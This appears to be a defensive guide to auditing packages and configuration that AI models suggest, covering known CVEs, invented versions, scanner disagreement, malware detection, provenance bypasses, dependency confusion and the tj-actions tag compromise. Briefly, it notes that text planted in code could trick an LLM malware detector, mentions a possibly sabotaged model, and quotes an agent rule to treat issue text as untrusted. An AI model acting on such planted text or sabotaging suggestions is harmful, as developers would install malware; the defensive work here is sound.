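Wang and colleagues looked up only the libraries named in the answers. Including transitive dependencies would probably have raised the rates. They also took one answer per prompt and did not test agents, which can look up current releases before choosing.

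### Whether a later release would help

Wang and colleagues found 1,289 different vulnerable pairs of library and version. They report that for 95% of these, no release with the same major version (the number before the first dot) was free of known vulnerabilities. If so, most repairs would require a new major version, which may mean changing the program.

Some of the most common cases contradict this. Django 6.0.2 fixed the six flaws in 6.0.1, and Django 4.2.28, released the same day, fixed them in the series that the models suggested most often. For requests 2.31.0, the relevant public records are CVE-2024-35195, fixed in 2.32.0, and CVE-2024-47081, fixed in 2.32.4. A developer could fix both flaws while staying on version 2.

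The outdated release list could explain the mistake for Django but not for requests, whose fixes came out in 2024 and 2025. The researchers describe the whole major version as "affected by at least one CVE", so they may have ruled out any major version that contained a single vulnerable release. That would be a different and much less serious finding. Elsewhere, they found a release with no known CVE for 91% of the libraries.

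According to OSV's *GHSA-3ww4-gg4f-jr7f* (2024), every 41.x release of the Python package cryptography has an RSA flaw that was fixed in 42.0.0, so getting the fix means moving to a new major version. That move may require few changes to the program, because cryptography went from version 41 to version 50 in about three years. An auditor should look up each later release and test the program with the oldest one that has no known vulnerabilities.

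### Version numbers that nobody released

Models sometimes invent a version of a real package. Of 26,691 library mentions in the inline answers, 2,998 (11%) matched no published release. Most of these versions followed the library's usual numbering but had never existed. For example, three models repeatedly suggested `opencv-python==4.8.0`, but the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. In another 241 cases, the lookup failed because the model's import name differed from the package name. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which models invented versions most often, so only the overall rate is usable.

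An invented version is less dangerous than an invented package name. The install fails, and an outsider can't publish the missing release, because PyPI accepts new releases only from the package's own maintainers. The risk is that a developer or agent may then replace the invented version with an old one that installs. The audit should record both the invented version and its replacement.

Real versions can also fail to install. Python 3.12 removed distutils, a module many older packages need, and the versions a model chose sometimes conflicted with one another. In the inline answers, 7.6% to 26.3% of tasks contained a known vulnerability and also passed a check that the packages installed and the code matched them, compared with 36.70% to 55.70% that contained a known vulnerability overall. So many of the vulnerable suggestions would have caused an error before they caused a security problem.

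Users of older Python versions have less of this accidental protection. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on BigCodeBench, an existing set of programming tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2's inline answers passed the same check 34% of the time on Python 3.12 and 91% on Python 3.10. An audit should use the Python version the organisation runs.

The researchers tested whether the versions or the code caused the failures in tasks where the model's versions had no known CVEs. They kept the code unchanged and tried versions up to three releases earlier or later. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, so the versions caused at least those failures.

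### Giving the model a safe version

Telling a model to avoid versions with known CVEs barely helped. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction to the inline prompt, no model's share of exposed tasks fell by more than 2.2 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. The training data may have described the flaws, but the models apparently could not connect a version number with its CVEs while writing code. The researchers reported the problem and received a reply from OpenAI's support channel that "there's no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions".

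Supplying the version worked much better. For each library, the researchers chose the newest release without a known CVE or, if every release had one, the release with the fewest. When they put these versions in the prompt, the share of exposed tasks fell to between 10.90% and 27.60%.

| Model | No help | Told to avoid CVEs | Given a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
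| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

Some risk remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without known vulnerabilities. The models also added libraries for which the researchers had not supplied versions. The suggested versions therefore still need to be checked after the model answers.

The supplied versions also made the programs more likely to work. On BigCodeBench, the share of answers that installed and passed the type checks rose from 16–77% to 79–92%. The share that passed the benchmark's tests rose for nine of the ten models and fell slightly for GPT-5.4. Adding descriptions of each library's functions made little further difference.

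A list of safe versions soon goes out of date. Django 6.0.2 fixed the February flaws, and about a month later Django released 6.0.3 to fix more. An organisation that gives a model such a list should regenerate it every day from current records. It should also enforce the list at installation, since a sabotaged model could suggest versions that aren't on it.

### Why scanners disagree

Most organisations will use an SCA tool for the lookup instead of writing their own, and the result depends on which tool they choose. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) compared tools on a common dataset built from OSV and found that they often reported different vulnerabilities for the same version of the same package. According to *Software Dark Matter* (2026), studies consistently find large disagreements between tools, because the tools detect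 packages in different ways and use different vulnerability databases.

Vulnerability databases differ in which flaws they list for the `cryptography` package. Safety's *CVE-2023-5363* (2023) links the package to an OpenSSL flaw that release 41.0.5 fixed by updating its bundled copy of OpenSSL. Corgea's list of 42 advisories omits that CVE. A scanner using Safety's database could therefore report a flaw in 41.0.3 that one using Corgea's list would miss.

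The affected ranges can also be wrong. GCVE's *GHSA-m959-cc7f-wv43* (2026) marks every release of the cryptography package before 46.0.6 as vulnerable to CVE-2026-34073, a flaw in how the package checks certificates. Debian's *CVE-2026-34073* page also lists its copy of 38.0.4 as vulnerable, but BellSoft's *CVE-2026-34073* (2026) lists 38.0.3 as not affected. BellSoft is probably right, because cryptography added certificate checking only in version 42. If so, the table's row matching 41.0.3 to this CVE is wrong. Database maintainers may leave the start of a range open when nobody has established which release introduced the flaw.

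Scanners can also miss software that no manifest lists. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) discusses code that developers have copied into another package, sometimes under a new name. Similarly, the Python package cryptography contains a copy of OpenSSL, and a scan of the Python packages finds OpenSSL's flaws only because someone published separate advisories for cryptography. Scanners also commonly miss software that people install by hand in a container image, according to *Software Dark Matter*.

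Checks can also fail when one tool lists the components and another looks up their vulnerabilities, as often happens with software from outside suppliers. *SBOMproof* (2025) found that the second tool may not recognise the first tool's package names, and then reports no vulnerability where one exists. Before trusting a clean result, an auditor can add `cryptography==41.0.3`, which has known vulnerabilities, to the component list and check that the second tool reports them.

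For an important audit, it makes sense to run two scanners with different databases and investigate the versions on which they disagree. The report should give each scanner's version and the date of its database. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a later change in the results came from the model or the scanner.

### Flaws that the program never reaches

A vulnerability that correctly matches a package version may still not affect a particular program. The photograph script uses only Fernet, a simple way to encrypt data with a secret key. The two highest-scoring older CVEs in the table don't apply to it. CVE-2023-50782 can let an attacker decrypt messages captured from certain servers, and the script is not a server. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-225* (2024) describes a crash that happens only when a program saves a key with the wrong certificate and also chooses a particular hash setting.

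The other CVEs in the table are also irrelevant to this script. GitLab's *CVE-2024-0727* (2024) describes a crash on opening a malicious file in PKCS12, a format for storing certificates and keys. The maintainers write in their advisory for CVE-2026-34073, which GitLab reproduces, that an attack requires an unusual arrangement of certificates. To rule out the OpenSSL records, the auditor would have to follow their links and read OpenSSL's own advisories.

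How much a known vulnerability matters also depends on where the code runs. An attacker may have no way to send input to a script on someone's laptop, but anyone can visit a public website. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* cites a finding that 37% of websites use at least one JavaScript library version with known vulnerabilities. Visitors can often see which version a site uses, so attackers can search for vulnerable sites.

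Reachability analysis automates part of this reasoning. A tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and checks whether the program can reach the faulty function. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), this analysis cut the alerts that needed manual inspection from 113 to 42.

*VEX-Bench* (2026) found less benefit from reachability analysis. The benchmark tests whether tools can distinguish projects that a vulnerability affects from those that merely contain the vulnerable package. Two widely used scanners, Trivy and OSV-Scanner, raised many false alarms. The researchers then tried OSV-Scanner's reachability mode and govulncheck, a similar tool for Go, on 30 Go projects. False alarms remained a serious problem, and in 70% of them the program could not reach the vulnerable code.

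The tools made these mistakes because a route in the call graph may never run. Suppose the photograph script had an option to load PKCS7 certificates, but another setting always kept it off. The tool would still find the call and raise an alert. The tools can also miss a vulnerability, especially in Python, where a program can choose a function by name while it runs, so the call graph may lack a route that the program uses.

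The two studies measured different things, and 30 projects is a small sample. Reachability analysis seems useful for deciding which alerts to read first, but too unreliable to justify dismissing a serious one without a person checking it. It is also harder to apply to Python suggestions. *VEX-Bench* tested it only on Go because only Go had reliable records of which functions each CVE affects.

Upgrading is often quicker than proving that a flaw is harmless. The photograph script needs only a newer version number and a short test. Upgrading also helps because a later change to the program might start using the faulty functions. Reachability, meaning whether the program can run those functions, belongs in a separate column from the lookup result, because a model that suggests cryptography 41.0.3 has made the same poor choice whether the program encrypts one photograph or runs a public server.

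## Checking real packages for malware and compromise

An SCA scan misses a new malicious package, or a new release that an intruder has published under a trusted name, if nobody has recorded it yet. To catch these, an auditor has to inspect the packages directly or delay installs until other people have inspected them.

### From upload to removal

OSV's records of malicious packages have identifiers that begin with MAL-. A record covers every release of a package that was malicious from the start. If an intruder took over a legitimate project, the record should list only the intruder's releases.

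OSV malware records arrive late because a registry makes most uploads available immediately. Security companies and volunteers scan new uploads, and when one of them reports malware, the registry's staff investigate and remove it. PyPI can also quarantine a project, which blocks installs during the investigation. Somebody then has to write the OSV record, and each SCA tool has to download it before the tool can warn anyone.

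The whole process can take hours or years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign whose operators had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. Public advisories still did not cover all of the threats in October 2026, according to *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

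### Inspecting a package

The auditor should unpack the package's files without installing them. For Python, fetching the archive directly from PyPI is safest, because `pip download` may run code from a source distribution. The checks below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Check | What it can catch | Honest packages that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Age and release history | New lookalikes, or a sudden release after years of silence | Every new project, and old ones that resume work |
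| Maintainers | An account that has recently gained control of the project | Projects that have changed hands |
| Link to source code | A borrowed link, or files that are missing from the public source | Packages whose build step generates files |
| Signed provenance | A release uploaded from an attacker's own machine | Projects that have never set it up |
| Install scripts | Malware that runs during installation | Packages that compile code when installed |
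| Compiled files | Code that nobody can read in the source | Pillow, cryptography and cffi |
| Difference from the previous release | Malicious lines added to a trusted package | Projects that have just rewritten much of their code |
| The same checks on transitive dependencies | A clean package that brings in a malicious one, as PromptMink's bait did | More of them, because there are more packages to check |

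Failing one check rarely proves that a package is malicious or compromised. For example, three of the four packages that the photograph script installs contain compiled code. An auditor can run the quick checks on every package, including transitive dependencies, and read the code of those that fail several.

In *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) marked the harmful lines in 370 malicious PyPI packages and found 2,962 malicious indicators, such as a hidden shell command or code that sends data to an outside server. The installation script, setup.py, contained 86% of these indicators, so it is a good place to start reading. The average package had its malicious code in a single file, and only 7.1% of all the lines were malicious. Marking one package took 75 to 120 minutes in a pilot, although deciding whether a package is malicious should usually be quicker. All 370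 packages came from a collection of already detected malware, so stealthier packages may hide their code elsewhere.

Wheels have no `setup.py` to run, but they can still run code before anyone imports the package. When Python starts, it executes any line beginning with `import` in the `.pth` files in its `site-packages` folder. The auditor should therefore look for `.pth` files as well as read `__init__.py`, which runs on import.

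The most useful way to check for a compromised package is to compare the release with the previous one, since the project's age, reputation and source link are all genuine. The auditor should compare the two archives from the registry, because an intruder may never have put the malicious code in the public repository. Warning signs include a new install script, a new dependency, a new network connection, and a long encoded string that the program decodes and runs. A package's first release has no earlier version to compare it with, so the auditor needs to read all of it.

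### What valid provenance shows

Provenance is a signed record of which repository and build process produced a package. On npm it usually comes from *trusted publishing*, which npm introduced in July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing permission that expires within minutes. The maintainer no longer has to store a long-lived password that an attacker could steal.

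Valid provenance does not show that the code is safe. On 1 June 2026 attackers published Miasma, a worm that steals credentials, in more than 30 npm packages under Red Hat's name. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) describes how the attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to add a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches (parallel copies of the code) in the project's repository. They never touched the main branch, which was protected. The analysis explains that npm accepted any workflow with the right filename, whichever branch it was on. The provenance correctly recorded the temporary branch, but nobody checked that record.

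Red Hat removed the packages and said it used them only for internal development, according to Open Source For You's *GitHub Trusted Publishing Bypassed In Red Hat npm Attack*. The security company Aikido advised anyone who had installed them since 1 June to replace their credentials, login keys and build secrets. Unlike a vulnerable release, malware may have done its damage before anyone removes it.

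*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. In October the security company Bloom disclosed a flaw that would have let attackers publish other people's packages without compromising any account. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026), npm identified a trusted repository by its owner and name but did not check the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository and includes in the token. If a maintainer had renamed, moved or deleted the repository, an attacker could often create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish the package.

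Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The attack worked only if the trusted repository had never published a version of the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before then. Under the fix, a new trusted-publishing configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity.

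A hijacked release would have had valid provenance naming the repository that the maintainer had once approved. But it would also have been the first release from that repository, so its provenance would have differed from that of earlier releases. An auditor should compare each release's repository, permanent repository number where available, branch and workflow with those of the previous release. They should also look into any package that suddenly loses its provenance.

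npm is also adding a human check for projects that still publish with long-lived tokens. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a token that can submit a release but not publish it. A maintainer must approve the release with two-factor authentication. npm aims to stop tokens that bypass this authentication from publishing directly in January 2027. The new tokens can still change which existing release npm offers as the latest, so a thief could presumably direct users to an old, vulnerable one.

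### How many alarms are real

Nobody can inspect every suggested package by hand, so auditors use automated detectors. Because malicious packages are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Let *p* be the share of packages that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious packages that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest packages that it wrongly flags:

```
share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)
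```

Suppose 1 package in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious packages and 1% of benign ones. In 100,000 packages, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged packages, or about 9%, are malicious.

The result depends heavily on how common malware is. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PyPI has 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, 57% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The estimate compares the 717,280 packages on PyPI with more than 10,000 malicious ones recorded over the years, but PyPI removes malware when it finds it, which leaves far fewer malicious packages available on any given day. Models also mostly suggest well-known packages. For ordinary suggestions, even a malware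 rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high.

Scanning only packages that look suspicious raises the share that are malicious, but harmless packages with suspicious features are also harder to tell from malware. Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks*, tested detectors on harmless packages with traits typical of malware, such as obfuscated code. Existing tools wrongly flagged an average of 34.63% of those from npm and 41.10% of those from PyPI. If 1 in 20 suspicious-looking Python packages were malicious, a tool that caught 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 41.10% of the rest would be right in only about 11% of its alarms.

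Their own detector, OSCAR, did much better, with false-alarm rates of 2.57% for npm and 1.23% for PyPI. At the PyPI rate, about 80% of the alarms in the same example would be real. OSCAR installs and imports each package in an isolated container, calls its functions with generated inputs, and records what the package does. This can expose malware even when its code is obfuscated, because the code still has to carry out its harmful actions when it runs. Malware that activates only on a particular date or for a particular user could still go undetected.

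False alarms add up quickly when agents install packages. In a contributed article, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, Adebayo (2026) cites Bloom's estimate that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting transitive dependencies. If those packages were all different and harmless, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce three or four false alarms per developer each month. In practice, the same packages recur, so an organisation can save each verdict with the file's hash and reuse it.

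### Language models as detectors

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues tested how well 13 language models detect malicious Python packages, using five styles of prompt and up to three temperature settings. They mainly used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged packages that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious packages that are flagged). The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 scored highest.

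The models missed few malicious packages but often flagged harmless ones. Recall fell below 0.5 in 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, while precision fell below 0.5 in 51%. Adding worked examples to a plain request reduced the average score from 0.74 to 0.23. With examples, eleven of the models never scored above 0.22, which is little better than the score of about 0.18 they would have got by flagging every package.

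The detection test used only 10 malicious and 93 benign files, one from each package, and the benign packages had at most 260 lines of code each. Four models had a perfect score in at least one setting. But even with no false alarms in 93 files, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. The models may also have seen some of the packages in training.

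The models' explanations were less reliable than their verdicts. When Ryan and colleagues asked models for the specific malicious indicators in 370 packages, 73.9% of the usable answers mixed correct indicators with false ones and missed some. The models often mistook normal installation code for an attack. They missed 75% of packages whose names imitated popular ones, and could not reliably recognise these imitations without download figures. An auditor should get such facts from the registry and use the model only to decide which packages a person reads first.

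*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reduces how much code the model has to read. The tool first searches for operations that malware often needs, such as running commands, opening network connections or reading passwords, then traces backwards from each one to the code that affects it, through up to three levels of function calls. DeepSeek-V3 reads only these extracts and judges whether they are malicious.

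| Language | Malicious samples caught | Alarms that were real | Honest samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 96.9% | 95.7% | about 4.3% |
| JavaScript | 88.9% | 93.3% | about 3.6% |
| Go | 87.5% | 95.9% | about 3.8% |
| Java | 88.0% | 97.1% | about 2.7% |
| PHP | 90.2% | 98.5% | about 1.4% |

The last column follows from the other results and the size of each test set. Nearly all the alarms were real because between a third and a half of the samples were malicious. If only 1 Python package in 1,000 were malicious, about 2% of MalTotal's alarms would be real.

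MalTotal's advantage was also smaller for Python than for some other languages. GuardDog, a free tool that uses fixed rules, caught 92.9% of the malicious Python packages, and 92.4% of the Python packages it flagged were malicious. It did clearly worse than MalTotal on JavaScript. On malicious packages published after DeepSeek-V3's release, MalTotal's detection rate fell from 96.9% to 92.6% for Python but rose from 88.9% to 92.5% for JavaScript, so memorised examples probably explain little of its success.

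Reading only extracts made MalTotal cheap. For 2,168 GitHub repositories, it reduced the cost of using the model from $86.25 to $5.19. A scan of about 120,000 repositories cost $338, or less than a third of a cent each. It flagged 1,553 of them:

| What reviewers found | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Malicious and previously unknown | 564 |
| Openly labelled as security research, testing or a malware collection | 487 |
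| False alarms | 502 |

An auditor should expect a far lower share of real cases among suggested packages, because the scan covered only repositories with suspicious signs of popularity, such as fake stars. The $338 also excludes the reviewers' work. One person spending 15 minutes on each flagged repository would need almost 390 hours.

MalTotal reads only a package's own source code, so it misses malware in the package's dependencies or compiled extensions. Zhao and colleagues also warn that attackers could put text in the code that makes the model classify the package as harmless. A sandbox such as OSCAR's fills some of these gaps because it runs whatever the package installs.

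### When a trusted package turns malicious

In March 2026, attackers added malicious code to litellm, a popular Python library for calling language models. The code collected cloud credentials and API keys. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues cite an estimate of 40,000 affected downloads of the package, which had 3 million downloads in a single day. That month, attackers also compromised telnyx, a Python package for phone and messaging services. In September 2025, attackers added code that stole cryptocurrency to 18 npm packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads.

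Suggesting `litellm` was reasonable before the malicious release appeared, dangerous while that release was available, and reasonable again once PyPI removed it. An install pinned to an earlier release would have avoided the malware. As with vulnerabilities, an audit should not count a compromise against the model if it happened after the suggestion.

Packages need rechecking for as long as anyone uses the suggestions. Each day, an organisation should check OSV for every release in its lockfiles, including transitive dependencies. If a suggestion doesn't specify a version, the organisation should recheck which release the installer would choose and inspect that release if it is new. It should also re-inspect a package if its maintainers change or its source repository moves or disappears. Storing the hash of each inspected file shows exactly which code a verdict covers.

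When a MAL- record appears, the organisation also needs to know which machines have already installed the release. Install logs can show this even if the current lockfile no longer lists the release. Build machines often hold the keys for publishing software, so checking them matters as much as checking developers' computers. The organisation should also delete the release from its caches and internal mirrors, since removal from the public registry does not affect those copies.

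### Controls at installation

A lockfile with hashes stops a new malicious release from reaching a project that already uses an older release. pip's `--require-hashes` option rejects any file whose hash does not match, and `npm ci` installs exactly what the lockfile lists. But if someone creates or updates the lockfile while a malicious release is available, the lockfile will pin the malware. Agents change lockfiles whenever they add a package, so a person or an automated check should review each change before the code reaches a build machine.

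Blocking install scripts stops malware that runs during installation. Most of the malicious Python code in *Unveiling Malicious Logic* was of this kind. npm does this with `--ignore-scripts`, and pip can refuse source distributions with `--only-binary :all:`. Some legitimate packages won't install this way, and malware can still run when a program imports the package.

Turning off scripts in npm doesn't always stop a dependency from running code during installation. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository can include a settings file that replaces the Git program npm runs. Since February 2026, users have been able to block such dependencies with `--allow-git=none`, but npm introduced the option with a default that allows them.

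Approved-package lists work best when they name exact releases. Many organisations would have approved litellm, and a list containing only its name would have let the malicious release through. An internal mirror that enforces the list can also scan each release before anyone can install it. The financial company Ant Group has run OSCAR on its npm and PyPI mirrors since January 2023, and in 18 months OSCAR identified 10,404 malicious packages on npm and 1,235 on PyPI.

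A waiting period makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as seven days. The package managers uv and pnpm support this through the settings `exclude-newer` and `minimumReleaseAge`, respectively. The delay gives scanners and registries time to find and remove malware, and it has little downside for routine updates. It doesn't protect against malware that goes undetected for longer, as some of MALFEX's packages may have done.

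Waiting also delays security fixes. With a seven-day wait, a project would have stayed on the vulnerable Django 6.0.1 until a week after 6.0.2 came out, while attackers could compare the two releases to find the flaws. A shorter wait would reduce this risk but give scanners less time.

Organisations can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but attackers can also call a malicious release an urgent fix. Someone should confirm that a public advisory lists the release as the fix and that the organisation uses an affected version. An intruder who controls the project might also be able to publish an advisory, so an auditor should still inspect what changed since the previous release. The exception should apply only to that release and any new dependencies that have passed the same inspection.

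## Checking configuration snippets

A project's package list can be clean while another line decides where the packages come from. Suppose a developer asks a model to put the photograph script into a container, and the model writes this Dockerfile:

```
FROM python:3.12-slim
COPY requirements.txt shrink.py ./
RUN pip install --extra-index-url https://packages.example.com/simple -r requirements.txt
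CMD ["python", "shrink.py"]
```

An SCA tool that reads requirements.txt will check pillow and cryptography but will not flag the second registry, whose address is only in the Dockerfile. It will also miss the operating system and the copy of Python that the Dockerfile's first line pulls in. Other settings don't change where the code comes from but turn off a protection, such as the certificate check that confirms pip has reached the right server.

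### Lines to extract

| Kind | Unsafe line | Safer line |
|---|---|---|
| Package index | `--extra-index-url https://packages.example.com/simple` | `--index-url https://packages.example.com/simple` |
| Container image | `FROM python:3.12-slim` | `FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>` |
| GitHub Action | `uses: actions/checkout@v4` | `uses: actions/checkout@<full commit hash>` |
| Downloaded script | `curl -O https://example.com/setup.sh && sh setup.sh` | `curl -O https://example.com/setup.sh && sha256sum -c setup.sha256 && sh setup.sh` |
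| Certificate check | `--trusted-host packages.example.com` | `--cert company-ca.pem` |
| Hash check | `GOSUMDB=off` | `GOSUMDB=sum.golang.org` |
| Install scripts | `ignore-scripts=false` | `ignore-scripts=true` |
| Workflow permissions | `permissions: write-all` | `permissions: {contents: read}` |
| Cloud permissions | `"Action": "*"` | `"Action": "s3:GetObject"` |
| Tool server | `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /` | `npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem@<version> ./photos` |

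An unsafe line is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the snippet is faulty. Rust's official instructions, for example, include running a downloaded script directly. The hash file in the safer version has to come from somewhere other than the download site, because an attacker who controls that site could replace both the script and the hash file.

The same setting can appear in several places. The environment variable `PIP_EXTRA_INDEX_URL` has the same effect as the `--extra-index-url` option in a Dockerfile, and npm reads its registry address from `.npmrc`. The lockfile `package-lock.json` also stores a download address for each package. The auditor should search all of these and record each setting with its value, file and line number.

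GitHub gives every workflow run a temporary token. With `write-all` permissions, any action in the workflow could use that token to change the project's code. *GHAgentCI* (2026) examined the safeguards in 9,265 workflows that run coding agents. Of the workflows that an issue or comment can start, 85% limited who could trigger them, but only 19% declared what the token could do. People may have written these files, so the rates don't measure what models suggest.

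Some projects also rely on written instructions. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) quotes a Microsoft Azure workflow that includes an instruction for its agent to treat issue and comment text as untrusted. The instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a read-only token limits the damage either way.

A *tool server* is a program that gives an agent extra abilities, such as querying a database. The one in the table reads and writes files, and the final slash gives it access to the whole disk. Its package appears in the agent's settings, not in the project's manifest or lockfile, so an ordinary SCA scan misses it. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) treats such settings as part of the software supply chain. An auditor should check the server's package like any other dependency and record which folders, keys and web addresses the settings let it use.

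### Dependency confusion

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed what an outsider can do with a second registry. *Dependency Confusion* (bram.us, 2021) recounts how he read a package.json file from a public PayPal project and noticed that it listed packages that were not on npm. PayPal had written them for its own use and kept them in a private registry. Birsan wondered which package an installer would choose if a public one had the same name.

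When a public package had the same name as a company's private one, the package manager often installed the public one, even when the developer used the right name. Exploiting this is called *dependency confusion*. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Birsan used it to compromise more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the problem.

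If a developer uses pip's `--extra-index-url` option, an attacker can replace an internal package just by publishing one with the same name and a higher version number on PyPI. The false pytest release showed this, and the torchtriton malware exploited the same weakness. A model could easily suggest the option to a developer who reports that pip cannot find an internal package, because adding it makes the error go away.

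The usual remedy is `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI with a single registry. CNCF TAG Security, a group that catalogues supply-chain attacks, recommends this change but was unsure whether every package manager had an equivalent option. The single registry must also supply public packages, and it must never prefer a public package to an internal one with the same name. Otherwise, the same confusion can occur on the server instead of the developer's machine. The package manager uv is safer by default because it stops at the first registry that has the package. Its `unsafe-best-match` setting restores pip's behaviour, so an auditor should flag that too.

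*slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* argues that the two attacks are worse together. This could happen if a model invents a plausible name for an internal package. The company's registry has no such package, so pip installs whatever an outsider has published under that name on PyPI. An auditor should look up every internal package name in the public registries and investigate any match.

### Movable tags and the tj-actions compromise

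Anyone with write access to a GitHub repository can usually move a tag such as `v4` to different code, whereas a commit hash identifies one exact version. The difference mattered in March 2025, when attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a proposed change alters.

The attackers redirected the tags of existing releases. According to *CVE-2025-30066 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 pointed to one malicious commit on 14 and 15 March. A workflow that had used the same release for years could therefore run new code without anyone editing a file, even if it specified a full version number such as v45.0.7.

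The malicious code searched the memory of the process running the workflow for secrets and printed them in the workflow's log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. ecosyste.ms puts the number of affected repositories at over 23,000, though some may not have run the action during those two days. OX Security reports no sign that the code sent secrets to a server controlled by the attackers, and says that workflows using a commit hash were safe unless someone had updated them to the malicious commit.

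A vulnerability lookup works badly in this case because no record existed during the attack. The record now covers every release before 46, even though the old tags were dangerous for only two days. To find out whether a project leaked anything, someone has to check whether its workflows ran on those days.

CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, names another action, reviewdog/action-setup, as the attackers' possible route in. An action can call other actions, so a workflow that specifies a commit hash for one action may still run a nested one by a movable tag. GitHub has a setting that rejects any action without a full commit hash. Semgrep's *Speedrunrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* notes that an organisation can try the setting on a few repositories first, and describes having to fix nested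 actions as well as a nuisance.

A commit hash that a model writes from memory may be wrong, and GitHub can accept a commit that exists only in a fork of the repository. The auditor should confirm that the hash matches a release in the official repository.

Container image tags can also move to a different image. The publishers of `python:3.12-slim` regularly move that tag to deliver security fixes, and an intruder with their access could move it too. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so pinning to one always fetches the same image. That image's flaws remain until a bot or a person updates the digest.

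### Which tools check which lines

Dockerfile linters check each instruction against a list of rules. *Taming the Drift* (2026) describes Hadolint as a check on good practice and Dockle as a check for security mistakes. Docker's own build checks detect similar problems. These rules can be looser than an auditor wants. For example, Hadolint flags an image with no tag but accepts `python:3.12-slim`, even though the image behind that tag can change.

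Checkov, Trivy and KICS scan infrastructure code, the files that tools such as Terraform use to set up servers, networks and access rights. They look for faults such as open ports and over-broad permissions, and Checkov also flags Dockerfiles that turn off certificate checks. Scanners such as zizmor check GitHub Actions workflows for movable tags, broad token permissions and places where an outsider's text could run as a command.

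These tools give different results, as vulnerability scanners do. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) ran nine scanners on 596 workflows and found that they defined weaknesses differently and reported different numbers of them. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026) tested scanners on 241 files, each written to break exactly one rule. An auditor can use the same method to find what an organisation's tools miss, with ten such files, one for each unsafe line in the table. The tools are likely to miss extra package indexes and tool servers, but a text search or a custom rule can catch both.

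The scanners also need checking. Datadog Security Labs' *case for github actions security* reports that a group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy and KICS on GitHub. A workflow that runs a scanner by its tag is open to the same attack as one that used tj-actions.

### Measured rates in infrastructure code

Most measurements of model-written configuration cover infrastructure code. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) gave 100 tasks to 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode, then used Checkov, Trivy and KICS to scan the resulting 1,196 files and 634 written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource (a server, storage bucket or similar item) as the human-written files.

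That gap does not show how models behave when nobody mentions security. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as an open login port, and only 15 described just a function. Those 15 gave a ratio of 4.01. An outside audit put 10 prompts in that group and got a ratio of 2.50. With all the insecure requests excluded, every combination still had at least 2.4 times the human rate.

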